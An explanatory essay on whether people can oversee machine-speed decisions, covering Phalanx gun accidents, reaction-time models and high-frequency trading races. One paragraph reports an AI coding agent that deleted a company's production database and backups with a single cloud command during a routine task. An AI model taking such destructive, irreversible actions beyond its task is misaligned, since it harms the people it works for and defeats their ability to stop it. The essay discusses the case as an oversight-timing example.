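# Humans and machine-speed decisions in trading, air defense and cyber operations

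## Decision loops and the places a person can have in them

In financial trading, missile defense and network defense, machines make some decisions because a person would respond too late. A program sends an order to an exchange, a gun fires on a missile or a security system cuts a connection, and the people in charge find out afterwards. They still have some control because they choose the rules, switch the machine on, watch what it does and can change it. How useful that control is depends largely on timing, and so does the more recent hope that a device reading brain signals could bring human judgment back into decisions this fast.

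A minor accident in the Gulf War is a simple example. On 25 February 1991 the American frigate USS Jarrett was escorting the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. The frigate carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that in its automatic mode picks out incoming missiles and shoots at them without an order from the crew. The Missouri released chaff, a decoy against radar-guided missiles, and the Jarrett's gun fired a burst at it. About four rounds hit the battleship, and one passed through a guest berth, but there were no casualties.

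Accounts differ on why the gun fired. The US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* reports that investigators attributed the firing to a malfunction during a real missile attack. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the real attack had come hours earlier and this was a false alarm, raised when another ship saw smoke from a burning oil well and reported a likely missile. The gun, already in automatic mode, then locked on to the chaff. In this account, the gun worked as designed but fired at the wrong object. In both accounts, nobody approved the burst, and it ended before anyone could object.

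Keeping the gun under manual control is also risky. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew had only a few seconds after a lookout sighted the missile, and that they were still switching the Phalanx from manual to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

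### The loop and its window

A decision loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing the result. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory study of air defense, traces the loop through a person and a machine. Displays show the state of the equipment and the outside world. An operator reads the displays, decides what to do, and moves a control. The control changes the equipment, which changes the displays. Engineers call such a loop closed because following it from any point leads back to that point.

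Latency, the time between an event and the response to it, depends on the people and the equipment. The response window, the time within which a response still changes the outcome, depends on the situation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, the Phalanx gun can destroy a missile that comes within about a mile of the ship. A missile flying near the speed of sound covers that mile in roughly five seconds, so the gun's response window is about five seconds regardless of who is on watch.

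A person fits into a loop only if

time to perceive + time to decide + time to act + machine delay < response window

where the machine delay is the time the equipment needs to detect the event, show it to the person and carry out the person's command.

Any of the four terms can use up the window. On the Stark, slow reflexes may not have been the problem. Navy investigators concentrated on why the ship had failed to detect the missile. In the timeline of the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the lookout's warning reached the ship's combat information center, but nobody there relayed it to the tactical action officer, so even an officer with instant reactions would have started just as late.

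A more recent case had a longer window but the same result. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. It used a single command to the company's cloud provider, and the deletion took nine seconds, by the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The founder said in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* that the agent had been working on a routine task and had run into mismatched login credentials. People rarely watch a routine task closely enough to catch such a command. Even someone who was watching could press a key within nine seconds but would have very little time to first notice the command, work out what it would destroy and find the right key.

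Of the four terms, the time to decide is the easiest to understate. An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief argued in 2026 that a reviewer who cannot check the machine's work in the time allowed will drift into approving whatever appears on the screen, and the review then adds delay without adding safety. The test therefore has to count the time a person needs to make a judgment, which may be far longer than the time needed to click. Both sides of the inequality also vary from case to case, so in practice the test gives the share of cases in which a person can act in time.

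### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the machine does not act until that person approves. A person is on the loop when the machine acts unless that person stops it. A veto is a human signal that stops or reverses a machine's action. People are out of the loop when nobody can approve or stop an individual action, though people may have set the rules that govern it.

A ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, marks the boundaries well. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, so the operator is in the loop. At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and is on the loop. From level 7 upward the computer acts first. At level 7 it then informs the operator, at level 8 it does so only if asked, at level 9 only if its own program calls for it, and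 at level 10 it ignores the operator. The boundary between levels 6 and 7 is less sharp when someone can still undo the action, because an operator who learns of it promptly can still veto it after the fact.

Other writers use the same terms differently. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) counts a person who can start or stop the automation as in the loop, and reserves "on the loop" for someone who controls only its planning. Shortly before its 2023 revision, the US military's main directive on autonomous weapons did not contain the phrase "in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. A four-star general had nonetheless described having a human in the decision as Pentagon policy.

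A person in the loop differs from a person on the loop in the default, meaning what happens when the person doesn't respond. In an invented example, an archive has equipment that smothers fires with gas. The gas saves the room if it comes within 20 seconds of an alarm, but after that the fire has spread. A guard looks at a camera picture and decides whether the fire is real. The guard always judges correctly but answers within 20 seconds on only 60 percent of alarms. In one year the sensors raise 50 alarms, 10 for real fires and 40 for dust or steam.

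With the guard in the loop, the machine releases gas only if the guard approves. The guard is late for 4 of the 10 fires, and those 4 spread. No false alarm releases any gas. The owner then changes the default, so that the machine counts down 20 seconds and releases the gas unless the guard presses stop. All 10 fires go out, but the guard is late for 16 of the 40 false alarms, and each time the gas floods a room that isn't on fire. The guard is no slower than before, but the delays now cause unnecessary gas releases instead of letting fires spread.

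Let *q* be the share of alarms the guard answers too late, *R* the yearly number of real fires and *F* the yearly number of false alarms. The yearly loss from waiting for approval is *q* × *R* × (the loss from a spread fire). The yearly loss from acting unless stopped is *q* × *F* × (the loss from a needless release). A faster guard lowers *q*, which reduces both losses in the same proportion and so does not change which arrangement is better. That depends on how common real fires and false alarms are and how bad each mistake is. If a burnt room is a loss of 100 and a needless release a loss of 5, waiting loses 400 a year and acting loses 80. If an archivist might be inside and the gas could suffocate them, waiting can easily be the better arrangement.

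US weapons policy contains a trade of this kind. The Pentagon requires a senior-level review of some autonomous weapons but exempts certain defensive systems under an operator's supervision, among them those that protect installations from "time-critical or saturation attacks", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The exemption covers systems that fire at materiel, where a mistaken shot usually costs less than a missed one. (A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reported.)

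If the archive's window shrinks from 20 seconds to 2, the guard is always too late. A guard in the loop fails to put out any fire, and a guard on the loop has a stop button but can't press it in time. Human Rights Watch made the same point about weapons in 2012, when it classed some systems with a person on the loop as fully autonomous because supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. The Jarrett's gun comes close to this description, because its crew could have prevented only a second burst by taking it out of automatic mode.

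### Inner and outer loops

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the general problem three decades before that burst. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that because human action is slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". His example was a driver whose car hits a wall before he can see the danger and stop.

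Wiener thought that people need both a way to stop a machine and the knowledge of when to stop it. When a machine processes data faster than people can follow, they may learn too late that they should stop it, even with the switch within easy reach. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the limbs send back no information about where they are.

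Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had written a well-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He argued that a machine has no will and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer, "as specified in advance" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel may well be right, but a machine that follows a mistaken instruction exactly can still finish before its programmer sees the mistake. Wiener's advice for machines too fast to interrupt was to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into them is the one people really want.

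That advice moves the human decision to a different loop. The inner loop handles a single case, such as one order, one missile or one connection. In the slower outer loops, people set limits, watch results and change the rules. The War Zone recounts that on the morning of the Jarrett accident, with an Iraqi missile approaching, the Missouri's crew switched the battleship's own four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic. The guns never fired. Choosing the mode was an outer-loop decision, and the crew had time to make it even though nobody aboard could have aimed and timed the shots.

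Sheridan called this division of labor supervisory control. He defined it as one or more operators continually programming a computer and receiving information from it, while the computer senses and acts on the process through its own equipment. The operators set the goals and leave the moment-to-moment work to the computer. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system, which has an automatic mode, are supervisors in this sense.

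Hawley and colleagues report that the idea of splitting control between people and machines came from spaceflight. A radio signal between the ground and a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so controllers on Earth cannot steer the spacecraft in real time, however quickly they react. Sheridan proposed that they share control with the systems on board.

Sheridan also drew the supervisor's work as three nested loops. The innermost is within monitoring, where a sign of something odd leads the supervisor to watch more closely. The middle loop runs from intervening back to teaching, because a person who steps in usually ends by giving the computer a new goal. The outermost runs from learning back to planning, because people can seldom plan well for the next event without learning from the last. Wiener had noticed a similar layering in chess, where a player follows one policy through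 a game and revises it only after studying the record of many games.

Outer loops are slower, but they also have response windows. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum output. Its owner can stop the line on any day but still goes bankrupt, left with unsalable bottles, after learning six months late that production should have stopped. A limit on a trading program or a rule for a missile battery can fail in the same way if people see the results only after the damage has grown large.

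Besides setting the rules beforehand or slowing the machine, people could address the mismatch in speed by speeding up their own side of the loop with a neural link, or brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. The oldest way to read brain signals without surgery is electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. A neural link might pass a person's objection to a machine before the person could press a button, but it would not help when nobody relayed a lookout's warning or when a signal was still crossing space. Its value therefore depends on which part of the human delay keeps people out of these loops, and on whether anyone can remove that part.

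## How long a human decision takes, and why

People need about a fifth of a second to respond to something they see, even when they have nothing to decide. Psychologists measure this with simple reaction tests, in which a person waits for one known signal and gives one known response. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds (ms) on average, or 213 ms after subtracting the delays of the screen and the mouse. Other large studies have found averages from 233 to almost 400 ms. Equipment delays, which can be as long as 100 ms, may explain part of that spread.

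### Sensing, deciding and moving

Woods and colleagues also had everyone tap a button as fast as they could, to estimate how long the press itself takes. The press took about 100 ms, which left about 131 ms of the reaction time for detecting the bull's-eye. Reactions slowed by roughly half a millisecond per year of age because older people were slower to press, though they detected the bull's-eye as quickly as younger people.

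Brain recordings give a similar figure for sensing. In the EEG experiment in *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, a standard visual response appeared at the back of the head about 105 to 114 ms after an arrow came up on screen, and participants pressed a key at about 265 ms.

Movement time depends on which part of the body has to move. A nerve signal takes only about 23 ms to travel from the motor area of the brain to the muscles of the hand (Jana, Hannah and colleagues, 2020, *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*). The rest of the time for a button press goes into building up force in the muscle and pushing the button down. Reaching with the whole arm takes far longer, about 400 ms in one experiment (Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah, 2025, *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism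 of Human Action Stopping*).

Deciding can be the shortest part of a response. *Saccadic inhibition interrupts ongoing oculomotor activity* estimates that observers in a hurry need only 25 to 50 ms of processing to choose correctly at least three times out of four when the colors are easy to tell apart. That figure excludes the time signals take to travel through the nervous system, and it applies to a very easy question answered with an eye movement. Harder questions can take many times as long. People also have more control over how long they take to decide than over any other part of the response.

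### Choosing among options

Responses usually slow down as the number of options grows. *Information Theory and Cognition* describes an early demonstration, published by the German researcher Merkel in 1885. People rested their ten fingers on ten keys. Each finger stood for a numeral, Arabic for the right hand and Roman for the left, and when a numeral appeared they lifted the matching finger. The psychologist William Hick later found that reaction time in such tasks rises with the logarithm of the number of options. The usual form of Hick's law is

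*T* = *T*₀ + *b* × log₂(*N*)

where *N* is the number of equally likely options, *b* is the time added by each doubling of *N*, and *T*₀ covers sensing, moving and a minimum time to decide. Hick himself used *N* + 1, because he counted "no signal yet" as one more possibility.

The time added by extra options can be small. In *Proximal procrastination of saccades*, people moved their eyes to a target about 40 ms later when they had two targets to choose from than when they had one. If each doubling of the number of targets added another 40 ms, eight targets would take 120 ms longer than one.

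Hick's explanation was that a person resembles a communication channel with a fixed capacity, so each doubling of the options adds one bit to transmit. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes the psychologist Donald Laming, who rejected this explanation because the theorem behind it depends on sophisticated coding, which is impossible when signals arrive one at a time.

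The effects of practice are also hard to reconcile with a fixed capacity. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites research in which the number of options made no difference to well-trained people's reaction time. Much of the delay from having more options therefore seems to come from working out which response belongs to which signal. An operator who has drilled a dozen responses may lose almost no time choosing among them, but drills only cover situations that somebody foresaw.

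### Buying accuracy with time

A judgment can also be slow because the evidence is unclear and the person needs more of it. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use widely for quick choices between two answers, describes this as keeping a running total of the evidence. The archive guard in the earlier example has to tell smoke from dust on a flickering camera picture. Each moment brings a little more evidence, most of which points to the right answer, though some points the other way by chance. The total starts halfway between two thresholds, one for each answer, and moves up or down as evidence arrives. The guard answers when the total reaches either threshold.

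Three quantities describe the guard. The drift *v* is the average amount of evidence gained per second, which is higher for a clear picture or a skilled guard. The separation *a* is the distance between the thresholds, and a cautious guard has a larger one. The non-decision time covers sensing and moving. Over a very short time d*t*, the total *x* changes by

d*x* = *v* d*t* + d*W*

where d*W* is random noise, scaled so that it has a standard deviation of 1 over one second. If the total starts exactly halfway, then

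error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(*av*))

mean decision time = (*a* / 2*v*) × tanh(*av* / 2)

Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, give both formulas in an equivalent form. The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows. For a very cautious guard, tanh is close to 1, so the decision time is about the distance to a threshold, *a*/2, divided by the speed *v*. For a hasty guard, tanh is smaller, because noise alone often carries the total to a threshold early.

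Suppose the drift *v* is 2 and the separation *a* is 1.5. The product *av* is 3, so the error rate is 1/(1 + 20.1), or about 5 percent. The mean decision time is 0.375 × 0.905, or about 340 ms. If the guard halves the separation to 0.75, the mean time falls to about 120 ms, but the error rate rises to 18 percent. The original values are realistic. Tran, van Maanen and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Parameter Reviews in Cognitive Modeling*, collected estimates from 158 publications and found a typical drift of about 1.8 and a typical separation of about 1.4 on the same scale.

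| Drift *v* | Separation *a* | Mean decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 120 ms | 18% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 340 ms | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 750 ms | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 480 ms | 18% |
| 1 | 3 | 1,360 ms | 5% |

The careful guard therefore spends most of the decision time avoiding mistakes, with diminishing returns. Slowing from 120 to 340 ms prevents 13 errors in every 100 decisions, while the next 410 ms prevents fewer than 5.

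The last two rows of the table show the results when the picture is half as clear. With the separation still at 1.5, the guard is slower and less accurate. To get back to 5 percent errors, the guard has to double the separation, and the decision then takes four times as long as it did with the clear picture. In the model, the time needed for a given accuracy varies with the inverse square of the drift, so a clearer display can save more time than a quicker finger movement. Doubling the clear picture's drift to 4 would cut the decision time at 5 percent errors to about 85 ms.

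Psychologists call this exchange the speed-accuracy trade-off, and Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews evidence of it in animals from insects to primates. The best threshold depends on the consequences of an error. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) considers a person who wants as many correct answers as possible per unit of time, and finds that the rate usually peaks at an intermediate threshold. With a one-second pause between decisions, the guard with *a* = 0.75 does slightly better, getting about 0.73 correct answers per second compared with about 0.71 for the guard with *a* = 1.5. That calculation counts only the time lost to a wrong answer, and the guard has good reason to wait longer if a wrong answer also floods a room with gas.

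Performance in many tasks stops improving after 250 to 300 ms of deliberation, according to *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task*. In the simple model, performance keeps improving because new evidence keeps arriving and is equally good throughout. But a person looking at one blurred photograph soon runs out of new evidence, so looking for another second adds little.

The guard also has to see the picture and press the button. Tran and colleagues found that this non-decision time, spent sensing and moving, is typically about 440 ms, which brings the careful guard's average response to 780 ms and the hasty guard's to 560 ms. The non-decision time alone is longer than a whole simple reaction, but many of the experiments in the review asked people to recognize words or judge patterns of moving dots, and taking in a word is more work than noticing a bull's-eye.

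### Stopping an action already under way

A veto has to arrive before the action it is meant to stop has finished. The psychologists Gordon Logan and William Cowan described this kind of contest in 1984 with what they called a race model. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, explain the model and the experiment that goes with it. A person sees an arrow pointing left or right and presses the matching key. On about a quarter of the trials a stop signal follows shortly after the arrow, and the person tries to hold back the press. The arrow starts a "go" process and the stop signal starts a "stop" process, and whichever finishes first decides the outcome. The person succeeds if

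stop-signal delay + stopping time < time the key press would have taken

where the stop-signal delay is the gap between the arrow and the stop signal.

Researchers can't measure the stopping time directly, because a successful stop produces no key press to time. They infer it from how often people fail to stop. Suppose a person fails on 45 percent of stop trials. In the model, these are the trials on which the key press would have been among the fastest 45 percent, so the stop process must finish at about the moment that separates the fastest 45 percent of ordinary key presses from the rest. If that moment comes 420 ms after the arrow and the average stop-signal delay was 200 ms, the stopping time is 220 ms.

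Healthy adults typically need 200 to 250 ms to cancel a movement after a signal to stop. Jana and colleagues traced what happens in that time, using EEG, magnetic stimulation of the brain and electrodes over the hand muscles. About 120 ms after the stop signal, activity increased over the right front of the head. At 140 ms the whole motor system became less excitable, and at about 160 ms activity in the hand muscles began to fall. The stopping time inferred from key presses was about 220 ms. This is roughly 60 ms later, probably because once the muscles have built up enough force, the finger will press the key anyway.

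The race model is a simplification, and the stopping time it yields is an estimate. Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, review evidence that the two processes sometimes interfere with each other, although the standard calculation assumes they run independently. They also report that a person's stopping time can differ considerably between sessions.

The model also describes a person stopping a machine if the machine's action replaces the key press and the first visible sign of a mistake replaces the stop signal. But people in the laboratory cancel a movement of their own, while a supervisor has to judge whether the machine is wrong and then make a movement. The supervisor therefore needs the time for a full choice, which is longer than the 200 to 250 ms found in stop-signal experiments. The earlier test for fitting a person into a loop applies, with a response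 window that opens when the mistake becomes visible and closes when the action becomes irreversible. If a mistake doesn't show until the action is complete, the supervisor has no time to stop it, however fast they react.

Suppose a machine's action becomes irreversible after 1,000 ms, a mistake becomes visible after 300 ms, and the machine needs 50 ms to halt. The supervisor then has 650 ms to respond. A supervisor with the careful guard's settings takes 780 ms on average and will usually be late. One with the hasty guard's settings takes 560 ms on average and will usually be in time, but will misjudge 18 percent of cases, stopping some correct actions and letting some mistakes through. Based on a variance formula in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016), the careful supervisor's decision time has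 a standard deviation of about 240 ms, so this supervisor will sometimes beat the deadline.

Actions that take longer are easier to stop partway. In the arm-reaching task of Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues, people often got the stop signal too late to keep the arm still, but they stopped it before it reached the target on about 96 percent of stop trials. Similarly, a supervisor may be able to stop a machine from deleting a long list of files after it has deleted only a few, but can't interrupt a single command that takes effect at once.

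Real supervisors also see many events that look unusual but are harmless. Some stop-signal experiments imitate this with a second signal that people should ignore. Weber and colleagues note that participants may then stop at every rare signal and decide afterwards whether to continue. A supervisor can do the same with a machine if a brief halt does little harm.

### Outside the laboratory

The Phalanx gun's window of about five seconds is long enough for more than twenty simple reactions, or for six of the careful guard's judgments. People who were as fast on duty as they are in experiments could usually decide within a window of several seconds, but experiments leave out much of what slows people down at work.

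One thing these reaction times leave out is the effect of inattention. Participants in the New Zealand study knew that the next bull's-eye would appear within two seconds of the last, and the whole test lasted about four minutes, but their reactions still slowed by 9 ms from the first block of trials to the last. Woods and colleagues also counted any response later than one second as a miss, so the average excludes the longest lapses. *Multiphasic value biases in fast-paced decisions* points out that people who can predict the moment of a signal can begin preparing a response before it appears. Someone who has watched a reliable machine for hours cannot predict when they will need to respond.

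Attention can fail even under good conditions. In stop-signal experiments, Jana and colleagues estimated that participants made no attempt to stop after about 4 percent of stop signals, although they knew such signals would come. According to Weber and colleagues, children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder don't have a slower stop process than other children, but they have more very long stopping times, which suggests lapses of attention. Such lapses can matter more than ordinary slowness, because a supervisor with excellent reflexes who occasionally lapses for several seconds could have a good average reaction time and still miss a critical event.

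Unfamiliar situations cause another kind of delay. A person who has never seen a particular alarm first has to work out what it could mean and what anyone could do about it, which can easily take minutes. Neither Hick's law nor the drift-diffusion model includes this time, because the first requires a known number of options and the second requires two thresholds that correspond to known answers. Experiments mostly avoid the delay too, since experimenters tell participants what the signals mean and which answers they may give, and usually let them practice.

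Participants in these experiments also decide alone. At work, the person who sees the problem often lacks the authority to act on it, or needs a colleague's information to understand it. Each handover adds the time to speak, listen and decide again, and a single spoken sentence can take longer than ten simple reactions. A message can also get lost, as the lookout's warning did aboard the Stark.

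## Trading: a race that only the first one wins

The window for responding to a missile approaching a ship depends on the missile's speed and distance, while on a stock exchange it depends on how fast other traders act. An underpriced share is available only until someone buys it, so the window closes when the fastest trader responds, and it shrinks as firms buy faster equipment. On some exchanges it now lasts about three millionths of a second, while a simple human reaction takes about 213 milliseconds.

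Until the mid-1990s, people did almost all US share trading by telephone or on crowded trading floors, according to MacKenzie's *Material Signals* (2018), which draws on interviews with 194 market participants. Most US share trading now happens in five New Jersey data centers with tens of thousands of servers and hardly any people. MacKenzie roughly estimates that about half of it is high-frequency trading (HFT), fully automated trading whose profit depends on reacting faster than rivals. By the late 2000s, HFT firms had also taken over most market making, the business of offering both to buy and to sell and earning the gap between the two prices. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts early studies that found automated trading narrowed that gap, which made trading cheaper for investors.

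The core of a modern exchange is its matching engine, a program that keeps a list of unfilled offers, called the order book, and makes a trade whenever a new order meets the price of an old one. The offer with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the earliest offer does. For each stock, the engine handles messages one at a time in order of arrival. Trading floors had similar rules, but people there could treat two shouts as simultaneous, while a matching engine always puts one message ahead of the other.

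### One race, step by step

Many races start in Chicago, where traders buy and sell S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large US companies. On exchanges in New Jersey, they trade funds that hold the same companies' shares. The futures price usually moves slightly before the share prices do. Over longer periods the two move together, but over a few milliseconds they don't, because one has to change before the other can follow.

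Suppose a fund is worth $500.00 a share, and a market maker is offering to sell 1,000 shares at $500.01. A burst of buying in Chicago then raises the futures price, and the fund is now worth $500.10. The offer in New Jersey is stale, meaning it reflects the old price, and anyone who buys all 1,000 shares gains $90.

The news first has to travel from Chicago to New York. In 2010 a new $300 million cable cut the transmission time from 16 ms to 13 ms, according to the Richmond Fed. Microwave links later cut the round trip to 8.5 ms, according to *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, so the news can arrive in a little over 4 ms. Several firms' computers then send orders to buy at $500.01, and the market maker's computer sends a request to cancel the offer. Every message goes through a gateway, which checks it, and a sequencer, which puts all the messages for that share in a single line for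 the matching engine.

If the cancel request is first in line, the offer disappears and every buy order fails. If a buy order is first, its sender gets all 1,000 shares, and the other buy orders and the cancel request fail. The exchange notifies the losers that they were too late. Economists call this kind of trading latency arbitrage. The winner doesn't need to know more than the others or judge the fund's value better.

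In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim blame the design of the exchange for the race. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, the engine would still have to process one message first, and its sender would take the whole profit. If *N* equally fast firms are racing, including the market maker, the market maker's cancel request comes first with probability 1/*N*. With ten firms, the market maker loses the $90 nine times out of ten, an average loss of $81 per race. To cover such losses, market makers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay for it.

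Firms therefore keep buying speed even though they would all be better off if none of them did, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Cramton and colleagues propose holding auctions at short intervals, for example every tenth of a second, so that being slightly faster would rarely matter.

A human veto doesn't help in such a race. A supervisor could press a button to cancel all the firm's offers, but it would send the same kind of cancel request as the computer, about 200 ms later. If the firm required a person to approve each purchase, a rival would buy the shares first.

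### Counting the races

Ordinary market data do not show these races, because a failed message leaves the order book unchanged. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), the UK's financial regulator used a legal request to obtain every message to and from the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies. The data cover 43 trading days from August to October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, with times accurate to the microsecond (µs, a millionth of a second).

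The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel offers in the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Each share in the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's message most often arrived 5 to 10 µs before the first loser's. The average gap was 79 µs, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021). In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived second but got ahead because of small random delays inside the exchange.

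Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The figure depends on what counts as "almost the same time", and rises to 44 percent if that includes messages up to 3 ms apart. Even 3 ms is far too short for a person to react, so people couldn't take part under either definition.

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races would have shown a loss one second later. There were about 71,000 races a day across all 350 companies, so a firm that wanted people to review them would be paying for a great many decisions worth about £2 each.

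Six firms won 82 percent of the races. All other traders posted about 58 percent of the offers taken in races but took only about 20 percent of them. The races cost investors about half a basis point, or 0.005 percent of the value of their trades. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in shares are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from nine weeks of trading in London.

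### Speeds in 2025 and 2026

Trading has since become considerably faster. At Eurex, a German exchange for futures and options, an order that responds to a price change arrives at least 2,787 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second) after the exchange announces the change, because the exchange's own equipment takes that long. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that about ten firms respond in under 2,830 ns in the most active products. These firms' own systems therefore add less than 43 ns, about the time light takes to travel 9 meters through a fiber-optic cable. The exchange keeps the lengths of its customers' cables within 35 centimeters of each other so that nobody gains an advantage from a shorter one.

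The fastest firms use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a firm can configure for a particular task. STAC, which benchmarks trading technology, reports a minimum response time of 13.9 nanoseconds for one such system in a test with simulated orders, measured from the last piece of incoming data it needs to the first piece of the outgoing order. But *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, reports that the chips can apply only simple rules, such as whether a price has crossed a threshold. Firms that use software to make more elaborate forecasts aim to respond in a few microseconds. Faster machines therefore also make simpler decisions, though even the slower software is thousands of times faster than a person.

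Some firms even start sending an order before they have received the whole exchange message they are reacting to. The first part of the message shows its type, and the price and quantity follow up to 100 ns later. If the rest turns out to be uninteresting, the firm can redirect the order to a discard address. This practice, called speculative triggering, has led to a dispute at Eurex. The trading firm Mosaic Finance alleges that competitors took it too far by sending millions of malformed fragments a second, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*.

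*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) uses more than a year of data on one futures contract to show that the matching engine at the Chicago exchange CME often processes consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart. The exchange reports these transactions in packets sent at least 7.5 µs apart, so when trading is busy, even the fastest computer is working from out-of-date market data. Maciejewski's own receiver typically takes about 1 µs to update its copy of the order book.

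Cryptocurrency traders have sped up too. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines traders who exploit price mismatches by making two trades in quick succession. In one common version of this strategy on the exchange Binance, the gap between the trades was at first most often 70 to 80 ms. By the last months of the data, it was almost always under 10 ms.

People looking at a screen may also see prices later than the fastest firms. In 2015 and 2016, the combined US price feed delivered changes after about 1,128 µs, while firms with direct connections to an exchange saw them within tens of microseconds, according to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026). A delay of about 1 ms hardly matters to a human trader, and the combined feed has become faster since. But no feed can show a single current price for distant exchanges, because information cannot travel faster than light.

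The number of messages would be a problem even without a race. Deutsche Börse's trading system received 1.25 billion requests on 7 April 2025 and up to 201,000 in a single second on a day in June, according to the company's *T7 Latency Performance Updates* (2025). If each request required one second of a person's attention, keeping up with that peak would have taken 201,000 people.

### Do people drop out at 650 milliseconds?

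In a widely reported paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) claimed to have found the point at which people drop out of the market. They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps, defined as at least ten consecutive price moves in the same direction, totaling more than 0.8 percent, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520. These were far smaller than the flash crash of May 2010, when the whole US market plunged and recovered within minutes.

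The sizes of jumps lasting more than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of size made a jump rarer by the same factor. The pattern stopped holding once the researchers included falls shorter than about 650 ms or rises shorter than about 950 ms. They concluded that people and machines set prices together on longer timescales, while machines set them alone on shorter ones. In their model, programs that must act very fast can follow only a few simple strategies, so many of them make the same trade at once and the price jumps.

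Johnson and colleagues explain the 650 ms figure by pointing out that a chess grandmaster takes about that long to notice that the king is in checkmate. This is weak support, because reading a chess position is a different task from noticing a falling price. A trader who has already decided to sell on any sharp drop could press a key in much less than 650 ms, while one who wants to know why the price is falling may need several minutes. The analogy also doesn't explain why the change for rises comes 300 ms later. The researchers suggest that falls alarm more traders because most traders own shares, but they don't test this extra assumption.

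A more basic problem is that the data don't identify who traded. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out other explanations may require that information. How long a jump lasts is a poor substitute, because a person can take hours to decide to sell a large block of shares, and the order can still move the price within 25 ms. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 percent of such jumps. This is evidence against the idea that most jumps come from programs reacting to one another, though it doesn't show that people sent those orders.

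In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blame these crashes on the rules for routing orders between exchanges. US regulation protects only the best price on each exchange. Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at $50.00, 100 at $49.50 and 100 at $49.00, while exchange B has buyers for 100 at $50.00 and 1,000 at $49.99. A trader who wants to sell 400 shares quickly can send 100 to B and 300 to A, marked as intermarket sweep orders. The mark certifies that the trader has also sent orders to take the best prices elsewhere, so A fills its part at once without checking B. The price on A drops 2 percent to $49.00, even though B still has buyers for 1,000 shares at $49.99.

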